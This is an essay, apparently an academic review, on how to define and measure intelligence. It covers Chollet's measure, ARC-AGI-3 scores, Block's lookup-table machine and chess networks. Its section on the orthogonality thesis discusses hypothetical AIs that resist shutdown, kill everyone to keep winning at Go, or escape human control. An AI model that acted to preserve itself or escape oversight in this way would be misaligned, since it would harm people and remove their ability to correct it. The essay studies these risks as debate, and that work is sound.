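An agent's score depends on the resources it uses up on a task, so wealth alone does not lower it. Someone who can solve a problem for five dollars can still do so after inheriting a million. But the score also depends on when we start counting. Stalin looks extraordinarily efficient if we count only what he owned in 1900 as the resources he used, but wasteful if we count the labour of the whole Soviet Union.

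A and B have the same success, so dividing by resources ranks them only by the resources they use. B is ten times as efficient with time and A is 25 times as efficient with money. We need a price for an hour to combine the two. Leaving the examples aside, A has the lower total cost if an hour is worth less than about $53, and B if it is worth more. Which agent is more intelligent would then depend on the price of time. Dividing by brain size would also rank a rat with human-level abilities above a human, a result Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

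Hanson objected that dividing by resources makes little sense, and suggested that Yudkowsky use the economist's production function, which describes how output depends on each input. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving". If one mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, the ratios are equal, but he suspected that the second mind is better designed. He did not want to use market prices to weigh one resource against another, because valuing things well is part of what intelligence does, and because prices could not be used to measure the intelligence of a whole economy. He settled for ranking agents by their performance with the same resources. This can leave some pairs unranked, such as A and B, since A uses less money and fewer examples while B uses less time.

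Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources. This makes scarcity a condition of intelligence, instead of subtracting the resources a system uses from its score. "Insufficient" means that the system has limited processing capacity, that new tasks can arrive at any moment and need answers in time, and that nothing guarantees a task will resemble earlier ones. The more intelligent system adapts better under these conditions. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, does not qualify as intelligent because it is defined with unlimited computation. A pocket calculator does not qualify either, because its experience never changes how it works.

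Wang's definition separates intelligence from power, because an agent that succeeds by having more than enough of everything has not shown intelligence in his sense. But it does not settle the leaf example. If a blight is spreading and the growers need an answer within the hour, B succeeds and A may fail. If the disease is new and only 100 photographs of it exist, A succeeds and B probably doesn't. We would have to test both agents under many kinds of shortage, and Wang does not supply weights for combining the results into one score.

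**Chollet.** François Chollet, an AI researcher, was more worried about a different way of buying success. Given enough data or enough built-in knowledge, a designer can produce almost any level of skill at a particular task, and the skill then shows mainly how much the designer put in. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form, its score on a task is

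generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are everything relevant to the task that the system has before it starts learning, whether from evolution, a programmer or earlier training. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the extent to which the test demands something new. It is zero if the simplest rule that fits the training situations also solves the test, and it rises as that rule becomes less useful. Chollet averages over many tasks and counts a task only if the system reaches a set level of skill. He measures all three by program length, so the exact score, like universal intelligence, cannot be computed.

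If A and B began with the same priors, A is more intelligent, because it learned from a hundredth as many examples. If A's designer had built in a textbook on plant diseases, B might be more intelligent. The formula does not include time or money, although Chollet says one could add penalties for computation, energy or risk.

The agent that follows a stored copy of AIXI's actions has nearly perfect universal intelligence, but it scores very badly on Chollet's measure because everything it knows is a prior. Chollet doesn't need to say what kind of thinking intelligence requires to reach this result, because he marks the agent down for where its skill came from, which is a fact about its history. This excludes some of the cases that trouble supporters of the process view, but it leaves open how an agent turns a little experience into a lot of skill.

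### Ability and inclination

An agent may also fail because it does not want to succeed. The AI researcher Richard Ngo described intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks, and intended this as a more accessible version of Legg and Hutter's definition. A reader thought the two definitions differed, and gave the example of a child who takes Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of choosing the shape that completes a pattern, but has no particular interest in completing the patterns.

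Suppose the child could solve nearly all the puzzles but answers at random so she can go out to play. She is intelligent on Ngo's wording because she has the ability. Legg and Hutter's informal definition also mentions ability, but their formula counts only expected reward. If the environment rewards correct answers, she scores no better than a child who cannot solve the puzzles. The formula measures ability only in agents that try to get the reward, and Legg and Hutter assume that agents do try.

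Yudkowsky's measure uses the agent's own preferences, so it would credit the child for getting outside quickly, but an observer would first have to work out what she wanted. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky suggests inferring a mind's preferences from some of the evidence about it, using those preferences to infer its power, and then testing both guesses against what it does next. A tester could also offer the child a prize she wants. If her score jumps, the first test measured her interest more than her ability.

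Ngo also pointed out that the word "cognitive" stops his definition from counting a physically stronger agent as more intelligent. The word serves much the same purpose as McCarthy's "computational part", but it doesn't specify which tasks are cognitive.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the boundary of the agent

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of computer games that tests AI systems on something close to Chollet's definition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and takes one action, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to discover both by acting. To try to hold priors fixed, the designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and aimed to require only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

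To score each level, the foundation divides a typical human player's number of actions by the AI's and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI gets 25 per cent. An AI that needed 100 would get 1 per cent, though in practice the foundation stops a run at five times the human number. The official scorer, whose formula *VISTA* (2026) reproduces, limits a level to 115 per cent so that one lucky shortcut cannot dominate. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero.

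The foundation considered counting data, time, computation and risk, and chose actions as a single substitute for all of them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency. Actions are a reasonable substitute for data, since each action brings new information, and for risk. They are a poor substitute for computation because the score, like universal intelligence, ignores how long an agent thinks before each move.

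Priors are also hard to hold fixed in a system that has already learned from vast amounts of text. While testing Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier version of the benchmark, the foundation noticed that the model used the benchmark's number codes for colours, though the prompt had not mentioned them. The foundation concluded that the model's training data probably included a good deal of ARC data. The games in ARC-AGI-3 that count towards official scores are therefore private. To show how little a score on the public games means, the foundation released a program that gets 100 per cent on them by replaying human players' moves.

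When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark launched in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference comes mainly from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own model, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories so that it can keep using its earlier work.

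| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without saying that Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness.

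Later models have done about as well as Astra did with the adapter. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The list does not include the harness used, but its figure for GPT-6, 99.95 per cent, matches Astra's score with the adapter.

The scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent each belong to a combination of model and harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI had already argued, when discussing GPT-5.6 Sol, that a benchmark never measures a model alone. This seems right, because even the Standard harness supplies a kind of memory. Which score to use depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats every company's model alike. ARC Prize also believes that a future system with general intelligence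 should be able to solve the games with that harness.

The adapter score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people. The human players remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, and a person who forgot everything except a few notes after each move would probably do much worse. We would not usually call ordinary memory an outside resource. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter preserves what the model has worked out and does not supply strategies for the games. With the program that replays human moves, the people who first made the moves did all the learning. In Chollet's terms, that program adds a huge prior, while the adapter adds hardly any.

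The boundary is less clear when an agent makes its own tools. In another test, Astra could write and run code, and for a maze game with guards it built programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrols. Astra wrote the programs itself, but it was given the means to run them, while the human players were not given even a scratch pad. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

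Even after we settle the boundary, the efficiency ranking depends on which resource we count. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels. But that run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so Astra was about 25 times as expensive.

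## Whether achieving goals is enough

Even when a measure of success excludes wealth, tools and luck, something that does no thinking can score almost perfectly on it. Examples include the agent that follows a stored copy of AIXI's actions and the machine that Ned Block imagined in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to show that success alone does not make an agent intelligent. Other critics worry more about an agent that thinks hard about how to reach its goals but never considers whether they are worth pursuing.

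### Block's machine

The idea Block attacks grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Judges are an unreliable standard. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist, mostly by spotting words such as "father" and printing a stock reply, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Block therefore improved the idea before attacking it, by removing the judge and defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. People who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still have this capacity, though they don't use it. This definition is the effectiveness view restricted to the single goal of sensible conversation.

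Block imagines a machine that looks up its replies in a record of possible conversations. Two people can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, because typing speed is limited. A large team of programmers goes through them all and records on tape those in which the second speaker always makes sense. To give the replies a consistent character, the team might imagine how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that open with it, chooses one at random and prints its second sentence. After the person's next sentence, it finds the conversations that open with all three sentences so far and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can reply sensibly for the whole hour, whatever the person types, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

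His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to anything, then whatever has that capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine could have that capacity just by looking up stored replies.
3. Such a machine would not be intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not just that capacity, and it depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

Premise 2 relies on the number of possible conversations being finite, and the same method would work for actions as well as conversation. Block imagines Martians whose eyes send their brains a series of black-and-white dot pictures, like those in a newspaper. Only a finite number of these series can occur in a given time, so a robot could store an action for each one.

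Premise 3 is easier to dispute. Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, whereas Legg and Hutter's score compares agents with one another. Legg and Hutter could agree that the machine doesn't think and still give it a high score. But if the highest scorers might not think, the score measures something quite different from what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

Block accepts that intelligent beings could think differently from us. If Martians contributed to our journals and made films that we enjoyed, he says, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. He therefore requires only some "richness" in the processing, which is much less than the seven features that Richardson and colleagues ask for. He admits that he can't say what this richness consists of.

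### Could the machine exist?

The table would be enormous. If a conversation has 100 word positions and any of 10,000 words can fill each one, there are 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible sequences. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so storing one sequence per atom would take 10^320 universes. A conversation of 100 words takes less than a minute, and doubling its length squares the number of sequences.

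Most of these sequences are nonsense, but leaving them out still leaves too many. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. Even if only 10^15 of them mean anything, an hour's conversation of 100 sentences gives 10^1500 possibilities. Block also describes a more compact machine that stores one reply to each thing the person might say, so the number of branches depends only on the person's half of the conversation. If 50 of our 100 words are the person's, this machine needs about 10^200 branches. With Basic English, a simplified vocabulary of 850 words, it would still need about 10^146.

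Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. If a definition is meant to state what intelligence is, one clear case of success without intelligence refutes it, even if that case is physically impossible.

Whether this works depends on what the definition is for. Someone who follows Carnap, and wants a useful replacement for a vague concept, may not care about cases that can never occur, because such cases aren't counterexamples to general laws about real agents. Block anticipated this answer and objected that nobody had given any reason to expect the definition to be useful. Legg and Hutter have since given reasons, but they can hardly object that a table of 10^400 entries is physically impossible, because their own ideal agent needs unlimited computation.

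A table of all possible hour-long conversations would be too large to build, so a real program that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever comes up cannot be relying on one. Its success is therefore good evidence that it works out its replies somehow, even if success and thinking are different things.

One might also object that any such table eventually runs out of replies, whereas a person could keep talking. Block answers that people have a limit too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. We could say that a person would carry on if given endless life and memory, but that means separating a person's memory from their mechanisms for understanding language, which is already a claim about what goes on inside them.

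### Whose intelligence is it?

Another way to save the effectiveness view is to credit the machine's success to the people who filled the table. Block agrees that its wit belongs to them. If the machine answers with a clever pun, one of the programmers had already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Block compares the machine to a man who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once. We might think the man a genius until we learned that he was copying each grandmaster's moves against the other.

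But if designers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, it could produce replies that none of them had thought of. Block says that the machine's intelligence would then be its own rather than its designers', just as ours is our own even if our parents worked hard to produce it.

But crediting the programmers does not fix the definition. The machine would still have the capacity to reply sensibly after they had all died, and the definition requires only that capacity. Block adds in a note that the same tape could arise by a cosmic accident, in which case the machine would be just as stupid and there would be nobody else to credit. He concludes that the machine is not intelligent because its processing is extremely simple.

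Chollet's measure would also give the machine a low score, but because of its priors rather than its processing. If a creature were born able to reason through any problem, Chollet's formula would count much of that ability as a prior and lower the creature's score, whereas Block could call it intelligent.

A defender of the effectiveness view can still reject premise 3 and call the table intelligent, and nothing about the table's behaviour could prove them wrong. But this moves their definition further from ordinary use, in which learning how someone did something can change our opinion of their intelligence.

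### A limit on memory

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a definition of intelligence that the table seems to fail. He would count sensible responses as intelligent only if the resources the agent needs to produce them don't explode as the task gets longer. A limit on memory is a simpler condition with much the same purpose.

A table of the sums of every pair of ten-digit numbers would need about 10^20 entries, but the method of adding column by column fits on a page and also works for longer numbers. Similarly, an agent that succeeds in nearly all situations, but has too little memory to store an answer for each one, must be working out many of its answers from something shorter than a full list of them.

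Block replies that adding Dennett's condition concedes Block's point, because the condition is about what happens inside the agent. This is a fair reply to someone who says that the inside never matters. But a limit on memory is a very weak condition on what happens inside. It resembles the resource limits in several of the earlier definitions, and it doesn't require any particular kind of thinking.

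Block also asks whether the agent must avoid explosive growth altogether or merely postpone it for long enough. If it must avoid it, people may fail the test too, because our own methods may become unmanageable on long problems. If postponing it is enough, Block thinks that some compressed version of his table might pass. That seems unlikely once we set an actual limit. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^80 possible sequences of 20 words, so a table with one entry for every atom in the observable universe would cover only about 20 words of conversation.

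Block's better argument is that other strange machines would satisfy the condition. He imagines a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the movements of every particle in your body. It solves the same equations over and over, so simulating an hour takes only about sixty times as much work as simulating a minute. Block thinks this computer would be calculating trajectories, not thinking, although he admits his case is incomplete. This example is much less persuasive than the table, because a simulation this detailed would reproduce every step of your reasoning, and many people who hold the process view might count it as intelligent.

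Success with limited memory is therefore evidence of some kind of computation, but not necessarily of planning or reflection. To find out what a particular agent computes, we have to look inside it.

### Chess without search

Trained systems often fall somewhere between Block's table and an agent that explicitly works through its options. Chess is a good domain for studying them because it has far too many positions to store, and researchers know what a search looks like from decades of writing chess programs that use one.

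Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to play chess without explicit search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that does search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced about 15 billion estimates, which would have taken Stockfish 8,864 days to make one at a time. The network learned to predict these estimates, and it plays by choosing the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning. We might call this a search one step deep, since it compares moves, but the program doesn't generate the sequences of moves that could follow.

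The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in blitz, a fast form of chess. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. It can't have memorised the answers, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data. Stockfish did a huge amount of searching for the network, but it had never evaluated most of the positions the network went on to play, so the network's moves are not echoes in Block's sense.

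Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Ratings against people and against programs may not be comparable, programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and people tend to resign lost games whereas programs play on. This last difference matters because the network is bad at finishing won games. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a 100 per cent chance of winning, so it rates a win in three moves no higher than a win in five. It also has no memory of its earlier moves, so it can switch from one winning plan to another until it makes a mistake. To prevent this, the version on Lichess consulted Stockfish when its five best moves all seemed almost certain to win, so its rating of 2895 includes a little help from search.

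Search also improves programs that already play well without it. Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament that included two other programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without their usual search. The tournament ratings are not on the same scale as the Lichess rating against people.

| Program | Best rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
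| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | not tested | 2935 |

Leela with search should score about 93 per cent of the points against Leela without it, by the usual rating formula. Leading programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela on a separate computer rating list in April 2026.

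But a network can also learn to look ahead without anyone programming it to. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network that proposes moves for the chess engine Leela. This network has a Lichess rating above 2600 even when it chooses each move in a single pass through its 15 layers. They selected about 22,500 puzzles, out of 900,000, that this network could solve but a weaker version could not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should already be using information about h4 when it chooses the knight move.

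To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the internal values for one square, in one layer, from the changed version into the original. When they did this in the tenth layer for the square where the third move would land (h4 in the example), the average effect was large enough to reduce the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. Excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the next most damaging square would have reduced it only to about 37 per cent.

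They also found a component that often passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, deleting a single number in that component was enough to reduce a 50 per cent probability to 18 per cent or less. A simple program they trained to read the network's internal values identified the best third move 92 per cent of the time.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead in some positions, but Jenner and colleagues had chosen puzzles that seemed to need it. Most of the puzzles involved a sacrifice like the one in the example, and the effects were weaker in the others. Search also requires comparing several lines of play, not just following one. Cruz (2025) came closer to showing search in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, which found that Leela's network could process information about positions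 up to seven moves ahead and that it processed more than one line, although this varied greatly from position to position.

The network may look ahead and still not act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and attributes the failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) studies another network without explicit search and reports that it can combine what it has learned in positions unlike those in its training. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one of Leela's networks winning all five games against a player rated above 2100 without search. A grandmaster would probably do the same easily, so the result is weak evidence of the network's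 level.

So a program "without search" may still do something like searching inside its network. Someone who judges intelligence only by effectiveness can ignore this and record the results, but anyone who wants to predict the results should also study the process. Ruoss and colleagues could explain why their network failed to finish won games because they knew how it chose its moves. Its puzzle scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

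### Agents that never question their goals

An agent could look many steps ahead and never consider whether its goal was good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed for this in 2012 when he defined intelligence as roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", or reasoning about how to get whatever one wants. He also proposed the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. On this view, a brilliant agent might want only to make paperclips or count grains of sand.

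Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard case for AI risk shifts between this meaning of intelligence and a more general one. They summarise the case in two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the orthogonality thesis is true. The conclusion is that such an AI poses a risk of human extinction. Bostrom defined superintelligence in 2014 as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", which Müller and Cannon call general intelligence. They think this must include reflecting on one's goals, because people do that and sometimes change their goals as a result. If so, the first premise needs general intelligence, but the orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

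Müller and Cannon then ask whether instrumental intelligence could be dangerous by itself. A chess program that considers only legal moves is no threat. In stories about AI risk, the program realises that it would win more games if it had more electricity and nobody could turn it off. To realise this, it has to consider the wider situation outside the game. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They think an agent that can think like the general should also be able to reconsider its goals.

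Müller and Cannon's main example is a vastly improved Go program. People who warn of AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They don't expect it to conclude that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary, and ask why a program that can work out what is relevant to winning would never realise that it should reflect on its goals.

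In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replies that being able to consider a claim is different from accepting it. We can all consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and greater intelligence makes us less likely to believe it. The Go program could likewise consider whether killing everyone would be bad, other things being equal. But its only standard for "bad" is "leading to fewer wins at Go", and the claim is false by that standard, so the program's intelligence would lead it to reject the claim.

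Häggström also explains why an agent might reflect on its goal and keep it. The agent needs a standard to compare two goals, and until it changes its goal, that standard is the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser that considers protecting ecosystems instead will judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, so it will usually keep the goal it has.

In exceptional cases, a paperclip maximiser would change its final goal for the sake of paperclips. Suppose a stronger AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and any paperclips it finds unless the maximiser makes protecting ecosystems its final goal. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger AI will preserve a heap of 10^17 paperclips, so the maximiser agrees. Häggström cannot think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal in this way, so he thinks it makes sense to treat all intelligence as instrumental.

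This shows that the line isn't arbitrary for an agent that judges everything by one fixed goal, but it doesn't show whether a highly intelligent agent would be like that. People often seem not to be, although Häggström suggests that our flexibility may come from confusion about what we want. He admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that such stable final goals are possible.

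Häggström also accepts that the argument would fail if three disputed claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them would compel it to act on them. A superintelligent paperclip maximiser could then conclude that its goal was wrong and abandon it. Häggström is sceptical, and he points out that objective morality might not favour humans anyway. If it required maximising pleasure, a superintelligent AI might have moral reasons to convert human brains into something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

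Müller and Cannon consider whether an agent might recognise that its goals are wrong but have no motivation to change them, as in human weakness of will. They answer that anyone who relies on this possibility would have to argue for it separately and would no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

### Where the goals come from

Both sides of that exchange begin with an agent that already has goals. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that Legg and Hutter's definition also presupposes such an agent, along with a clear boundary between it and its environment, some general abilities, and a goal that makes some situations better than others. Real agents develop gradually. A baby learns to talk before anything it says is clear, and its aims take shape along the way. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that general intelligence "never starts with solving a problem but much earlier",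 in forming or identifying the problem. They call the whole process by which agents and their goals develop "open-ended intelligence".

An agent has to favour some goals over others before it can act intelligently in Legg and Hutter's sense. A universal goal, covering every possible goal at once, wouldn't remove this need, because progress towards some goals would undo progress towards others.

Some of this criticism goes too far. Legg and Hutter's environments can contain other intelligent agents, contrary to what Weinbaum and Veitas say, as long as a program could calculate how those agents would behave. An agent that identifies useful problems will also tend to score higher on universal intelligence, since it will usually earn more reward. But the measure cannot score the formation of a final goal, because there is nothing to measure success against until the agent has one.

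Weinbaum and Veitas offer no score of their own and say their concept "can never be spoken of clearly", which is a serious fault by Carnap's criteria. They disagree with Legg and Hutter mostly about how much the word "intelligence" should cover. A researcher can study how goals form and still use the word only for the ability to achieve them.

### What remains without the word

The disagreement over Block's table is about whether a concept of intelligence should include it. Both sides agree on every reply the table would give, so if they stopped using the word "intelligence", they would have nothing left to argue about in its behaviour. With the chess networks, two people could agree to call one a strong player that doesn't use explicit search and still disagree about how well it would play in unusual positions, which they could settle by testing it.

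Müller and Cannon's dispute with Häggström is partly about the word "intelligence" too, and partly about how AI systems would behave. If both premises used the word to mean the ability to plan in the world at large, Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity would no longer hold. But they and Häggström would still disagree about whether a system could plan well enough to escape human control without also being likely to revise its final goals.

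The answer people need depends on how strong a conclusion they want to draw. *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, a forum post by one of the paper's authors, restates the argument and concludes that a superintelligence might have a goal at odds with human existence. The possibility of such an agent gives considerable support to that "might". Another post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, criticises people for moving from this possibility to much stronger claims about how likely hostile AI is. An artificial mind need not care about fairness or its reputation, but we can't infer from this how many of the minds people actually build will be indifferent to them.

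Häggström describes a range of possibilities, which he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong. An agent's goals may change as it reflects, until they settle. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could end up with almost any goals. If all three claims about morality are true, all agents would end up with the same goals. There might instead be a limited number of possible final sets of goals, with an agent's initial goals determining which one it reached.

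## What success requires an agent to know

A robot that backs away whenever something comes close can cross a crowded room without a map. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued, in *Intelligence without Representation*, that all intelligent behaviour could arise in a similar way, from agents that keep sensing and reacting. AI researchers had traditionally written descriptions of the world into their programs by hand. Brooks thought that "the world is its own best model", and that these descriptions were ineffective and unnecessary because an agent can check the world itself whenever it needs to.

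Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, accept that later systems have largely supported Brooks, since agents without an explicit world model now handle a wide range of tasks. But Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) point out in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* that Brooks's argument leaves open whether successful agents rely on implicit models they learned. If every sufficiently successful agent must contain such a model, then even a definition of intelligence that mentions only success requires an intelligent agent to have knowledge.

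### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby gave a famous early answer in their 1970 paper, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps something else steady, such as a thermostat controlling a room's temperature. Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible. They measured predictability by entropy, a number that is zero when the outcome is certain and rises as the outcome becomes harder to predict.

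Conant and Ashby proved a weaker claim than the one in their title. Suppose a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another when the system is in the same state. If the actions lead to different outcomes, the regulator could make the outcome more predictable by always taking the same one. If they lead to the same outcome, switching between them does no harm but is needlessly complicated. So the simplest of the best regulators always responds to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby interpreted this fixed link between states and actions as a model of the system. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) observe in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem covers only good regulators that are not needlessly complicated.

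A constant policy, which takes the same action in every state, also satisfies the theorem. For example, a regulator might have to keep a photographer's darkroom at a steady brightness by opening or closing a shutter. Closing the shutter works by day and by night, so the best regulator keeps it closed. This policy is a fixed link between states and actions, so it counts as a model of the sky by Conant and Ashby's standard, although nobody could use it to tell day from night. Richens and colleagues don't regard a fixed response as meaningful evidence of a model. Nayebi (2026) remarks in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that a constant policy can be enough for immediate control but fails once success requires several coordinated steps.

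### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger theorem by using a stricter definition of a model and demanding more of the agent. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model is an estimate of all these probabilities with a known limit on its error.

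The simplest goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action there, now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, and the goal depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in the sequence. A goal can also include alternative sequences, in which case its depth is the length of the longest one. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, which takes a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault.

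Nobody can expect an agent to achieve every goal, because some goals depend on luck. Richens and colleagues therefore compare the agent with the best possible policy for the same goal:

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

The failure rate δ is a form of regret, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best achievable result. If the best policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. This must hold for all goals up to depth n. The theorem assumes nothing else about how the agent works or how it learned, except that it doesn't choose at random.

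The proof works out the probabilities in the environment from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a worn button opens a door with some probability P, which we want to find. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- step left, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most k times
- step right, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than k times

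The agent's first step commits it to one of the two options, so we only need to see that step. We then repeat the question with different values of k. If P is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings is 38 per cent, and the chance of at most three is 65 per cent. The best agent therefore steps right when k is 2 or less and left when k is 3 or more. It switches at three openings out of ten presses, so we can estimate P as 0.3 without seeing the door open or looking inside the agent.

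An agent with a δ of 0.1 would also have to switch at 3, because a wrong choice just before or after that point would lower its success rate by more than a tenth of the best possible rate. With a δ of 0.5 it could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so our estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. More presses give a finer estimate, but they also make the goal deeper. Ten presses make a goal of depth 21, counting the first step, ten presses and ten results.

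For any n greater than 1, Richens and colleagues prove that

|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The limits on the error for P = 0.5 show how much depends on goal depth.

| Goal depth n | Largest error if δ = 0.1 | Largest error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.2 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.0075 | 0.022 |

The first row is useless, since a blind guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. Making the goals a hundred times deeper divides the largest error by ten.

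The last column is surprising because an agent with a δ of 0.9 still needs accurate knowledge, even though it may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy. Over thousands of attempts, a small misjudgement leads to almost certain failure. At a depth of 10,001, the agent presses the button 5,000 times. If P is 0.5, the door will open more than 2,600 times in only about one run in 400. An agent that bet on more than 2,600 openings would succeed far less than a tenth as often as the best policy, so it must know that P is not much more than a half.

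The agent's error can be larger relative to the probability when an event is rare. If P is 0.001, an agent with a δ of 0.1 and a goal depth of 101 could be wrong by 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. But the theorem requires the agent to achieve a narrower range of goals than it seems to. The proof uses only a small set of either-or goals, so an agent that can achieve just those must already have enough information, in principle, to plan for any other goal in the same environment.

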